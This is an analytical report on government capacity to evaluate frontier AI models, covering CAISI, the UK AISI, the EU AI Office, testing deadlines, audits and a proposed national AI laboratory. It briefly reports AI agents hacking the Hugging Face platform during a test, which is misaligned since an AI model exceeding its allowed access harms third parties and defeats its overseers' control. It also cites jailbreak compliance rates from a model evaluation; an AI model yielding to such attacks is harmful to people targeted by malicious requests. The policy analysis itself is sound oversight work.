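In June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer judged that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome. Transformer described a contest between people with access to the president, including David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. CAISI also played a minor role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

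Technical evidence may have mattered more in the talks about restoring access to Fable, which Chris Fall joined for CAISI. Leicht writes that the administration was not satisfied until Anthropic had explained and demonstrated the classifiers that made Fable refuse dangerous requests. If so, officials relied heavily on the developer's demonstration, and they needed someone who could spot its weaknesses. There is no public record of how far CAISI's staff did this.

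Outsiders can easily misjudge who influenced a decision like this one, since CAISI could have persuaded Bessent in private without any journalist finding out. But he was not obliged to listen. CAISI's 2025 mandate, as set out in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations. It included no power over releases.

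### Why CAISI stopped publishing

Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, gave the order to stop publishing, according to Hindustan Times. He and Bessent wanted national security to count for more in evaluating models. Some of their colleagues were annoyed because they thought the new executive order gave another group work that CAISI was already doing. Developers do not always want weak testers, and OpenAI told officials that CAISI was important and should keep its power.

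The administration had already made CAISI's work less visible. On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for security tests before release. A week later, the announcement was gone from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Reuters could not determine why, but Hindustan Times later reported that the White House had told CAISI to remove it.

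A 2025 assessment shows what the public has lost. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. A company choosing a model could use that result, and another laboratory could try to reproduce it.

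Even then, CAISI was publishing findings that suited the administration. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the comparison as proof that "American AI dominates". Its publication doesn't show that CAISI would have been free to publish an equally damaging result about an American developer.

### AISI's influence

AISI has no power over releases either, but its findings reach both developers and ministers. AISI has found vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic then listed in their model documentation. Reporting a vulnerability before release gives the company a chance to fix it, and publishing it tells customers about it. Transformer adds that AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to other regulators' work.

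This comparison does not isolate the effect of expertise, because AISI also has more people and money than CAISI, and closer links to the prime minister than CAISI has to the president. CAISI has strong technical staff too, so skill alone probably cannot explain the difference in influence. AISI has had governments that wanted its advice. If a future prime minister did not want it, AISI could have as little influence as CAISI, despite having several times as many employees.

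Developers also decide what to do with AISI's findings. They can fix a fault, release the model anyway or stop offering early access. Companies that value free expert testing have a reason to cooperate, but less of one if the next test could delay an important product.

### What the AI Office can order

The AI Office has had power over developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, interview a company's staff, test a model itself and require the company to correct a problem. It can also restrict a model on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. tportal reports that the office needs a serious and well-founded suspicion of systemic risk to take the most drastic measures.

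Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) reports that the office prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue", in which officials question a developer about how it meets the rules. The office uses its formal powers later, if the dialogue does not resolve the officials' concerns.

The Commission sent its first formal information requests on 29 August, less than a month after gaining the power to do so, according to Mondaq. One set covered model safety and security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal dialogues.

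Officials making a legal request for information still need the expertise to know what to ask for. The Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer, but only if someone notices that it is misleading.

The Commission's next questions required historical knowledge too. In November, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and how their safety practices had changed as a result, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). To check the last answer, officials would need to know what those practices were before the incidents, and old safety frameworks and system cards would help them more with that than another engineer would.

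Verification remains a weak point. Uuk describes a letter to EU leaders in which think tanks, MEPs and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They said the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also urged the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market, which suggests that it had not yet done so.

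The law also has gaps that more staff could not fill. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear how far the Act applied when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July. An assessor might understand what had gone wrong and still have no clear legal basis for ordering a correction.

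The Commission must also be willing to use its powers. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under another digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences, Soares reported. Even if the AI Office gives commissioners good evidence against an American developer, they may decide that acting on it would do Europe too much harm.

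### When a test has a deadline

OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed different ways to give American testers legal authority. OpenAI published its plan in June 2026, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it provision by provision. Under the plan, developers would have to submit models to CAISI before release, but CAISI could not block a model, and a company could release it if CAISI missed the deadline.

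Khan points out that this requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI could test their models. In the example above, a body with 20 available testers could examine one model in four weeks. If another arrived on the same day, it would either go untested or get half the staff. An understaffed body would therefore let models through because it ran out of time.

Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system like aircraft certification, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Test results, including wrong ones, would then matter much more. A false alarm would keep a useful model off the market, and if the tests missed a danger, a dangerous model would reach the market with the government's approval.

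Khan also found that several of the necessary tests do not exist yet. There is no agreed method for measuring loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop those methods together with the companies it would measure. Khan sees this as a quick way to get the methods, and argues that the government could instead acquire the necessary skills and access itself. Either way, CAISI would need strong researchers, or the developers would in effect write their own tests.

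### Could outsiders do the assessing?

Independent evaluators working inside a developer could question staff and examine unreleased models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have both promoted outside evaluation firms. But the Associated Press noted that the companies can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them. If a foundation or government paid the evaluators, their salaries would be protected, but the companies could still limit their access.

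There are also few evaluators to place inside developers. Six at each of five developers would be 30 people, about as many as METR employed in 2025. A government would still need its own assessors to notice what the evaluators had not seen. For example, if evaluators reported that a model's safeguards had held, an assessor should ask whether they had also tested the version without safeguards.

An audit is narrower, checking whether a company follows a set of rules, usually once a year. Illinois is due to require outside audits from 2028, and California has opted for a registry of auditors. Under OpenAI's federal proposal, a developer would hire an auditor to check whether it followed its own safety framework. Khan objects that such an audit would not show whether the developer's public report was complete or its redactions justified. She suggests that developers file an unredacted copy with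 a regulator.

Any government that approves auditors must be able to tell good ones from bad ones. A draft federal bill would have CAISI license auditing organisations. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations, Transformer reported. The aviation regulator's experience with Boeing suggests that CAISI should also repeat some of the auditors' tests. Khan doubts that a private auditing market is necessary. She argues that with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent.

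The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 relies on the companies even more. President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing." Two months later, the Associated Press reported that his administration had not said how it would monitor them. Checking whether the companies kept their promises would mostly take historical expertise.

### A national AI laboratory

The US government could also pay for a laboratory outside the civil service. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre that the Commerce Department would sponsor and an outside organisation would run. NASA has a similar arrangement for its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology manages.

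The main attraction is that a contractor could pay more than the civil service. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the salary cap that covers most federal employees, according to the federation, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. A contractor could also offer researchers the freedom to publish. The laboratory could avoid the enormous cost of training a frontier model by testing models that companies had already trained.

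The federation says a prototype centre with a few dozen researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million, 13 times CAISI's appropriation. Recent centres of this kind took around 18 months to set up, long enough for developers to release several generations of models.

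The government would control the laboratory's funding, but the proposal does not give the laboratory a legal right to see unreleased models. The laboratory would have to work closely with companies and could end up depending on their goodwill as much as CAISI does. It would also help promote American AI exports, which could make it awkward to publish a harsh assessment of an American model.

The government would still need CAISI's experts if it had a laboratory. Federal rules require a sponsor to have enough expertise to evaluate the centre it pays for, and the federation expects an expanded CAISI to help oversee the laboratory. If the laboratory hired CAISI's best people at higher salaries, the government would have more research but fewer officials able to judge it. The federation recommends exchanging staff between a laboratory and its sponsor, which would limit this loss of expertise.

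| Arrangement | Who would pay | Who controls access to models | What the government must still judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators inside developers | Developers, foundations or government | The developer | What the evaluators did not see |
| Annual audits | The developer, under OpenAI's plan | The developer, unless the law requires disclosure | Whether the auditor is competent and checked the right things |
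| White House accord | The companies | The companies | Whether they kept their promises |
| National AI laboratory | The federal government | The developer, unless the law requires disclosure | Whether the research is sound and answers the government's questions |

### Would better-staffed testers slow AI down?

David Sacks and other White House advisers have warned that overzealous testing, whoever runs it, could slow the release of models and hinder innovation. A delay could do considerable harm if the model would have helped researchers find a new treatment or companies fix security flaws. A larger testing body might also find more reasons to ask for further tests.

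But once tests are required, understaffing also causes delays. The example above needs 80 person-weeks of work for each release, which would take twenty people four weeks and ten people eight. American drug approvals became faster after the Food and Drug Administration hired more reviewers and agreed to deadlines. Keeping the testers weak does not guarantee quick releases either, since the presidential administration delayed GPT-5.6 without CAISI's active involvement.

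A deadline is a sensible protection for developers if the testing body has enough staff to meet it. If it doesn't, legislators have to choose between delaying models that may be harmless and allowing the release of models that nobody has checked.

### Would they concentrate power?

Leicht has a different worry. He expects control over AI to pass gradually to security agencies and the president's advisers. In his account, officials first ask to see new models, and developers agree because they fear something worse. Once the National Security Agency sees models before anyone else, it can delay a release by taking longer over the tests. As more information becomes classified, the agencies can argue that only they know enough to decide. They could eventually use advanced AI to monitor everyone else's AI development.

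He thinks that the security risks are real and that some government control is inevitable, so he wants to spread expertise and authority among civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators. If independent evaluators were better at testing models than the National Security Agency, the agency would find it harder to claim that it alone should test them.

This is a good argument for hiring more assessors at CAISI, but only if they can disagree with the White House. By November, CAISI's officials were informally reporting to the White House. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics feared that officials would soften or alter the centre's findings to please the industry. Both could happen. If a larger CAISI reported only to the White House, its findings would inform the president but not Congress or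 the public.

The House bill would protect CAISI somewhat by establishing it in law. It also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, and some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State. Those departments do not have Commerce's duty to promote business, but a move to the Department of War would probably make more of CAISI's work secret. Wherever the centre ends up, Congress could require it to publish a summary of each assessment within a fixed time, leaving out details that would help an attacker.
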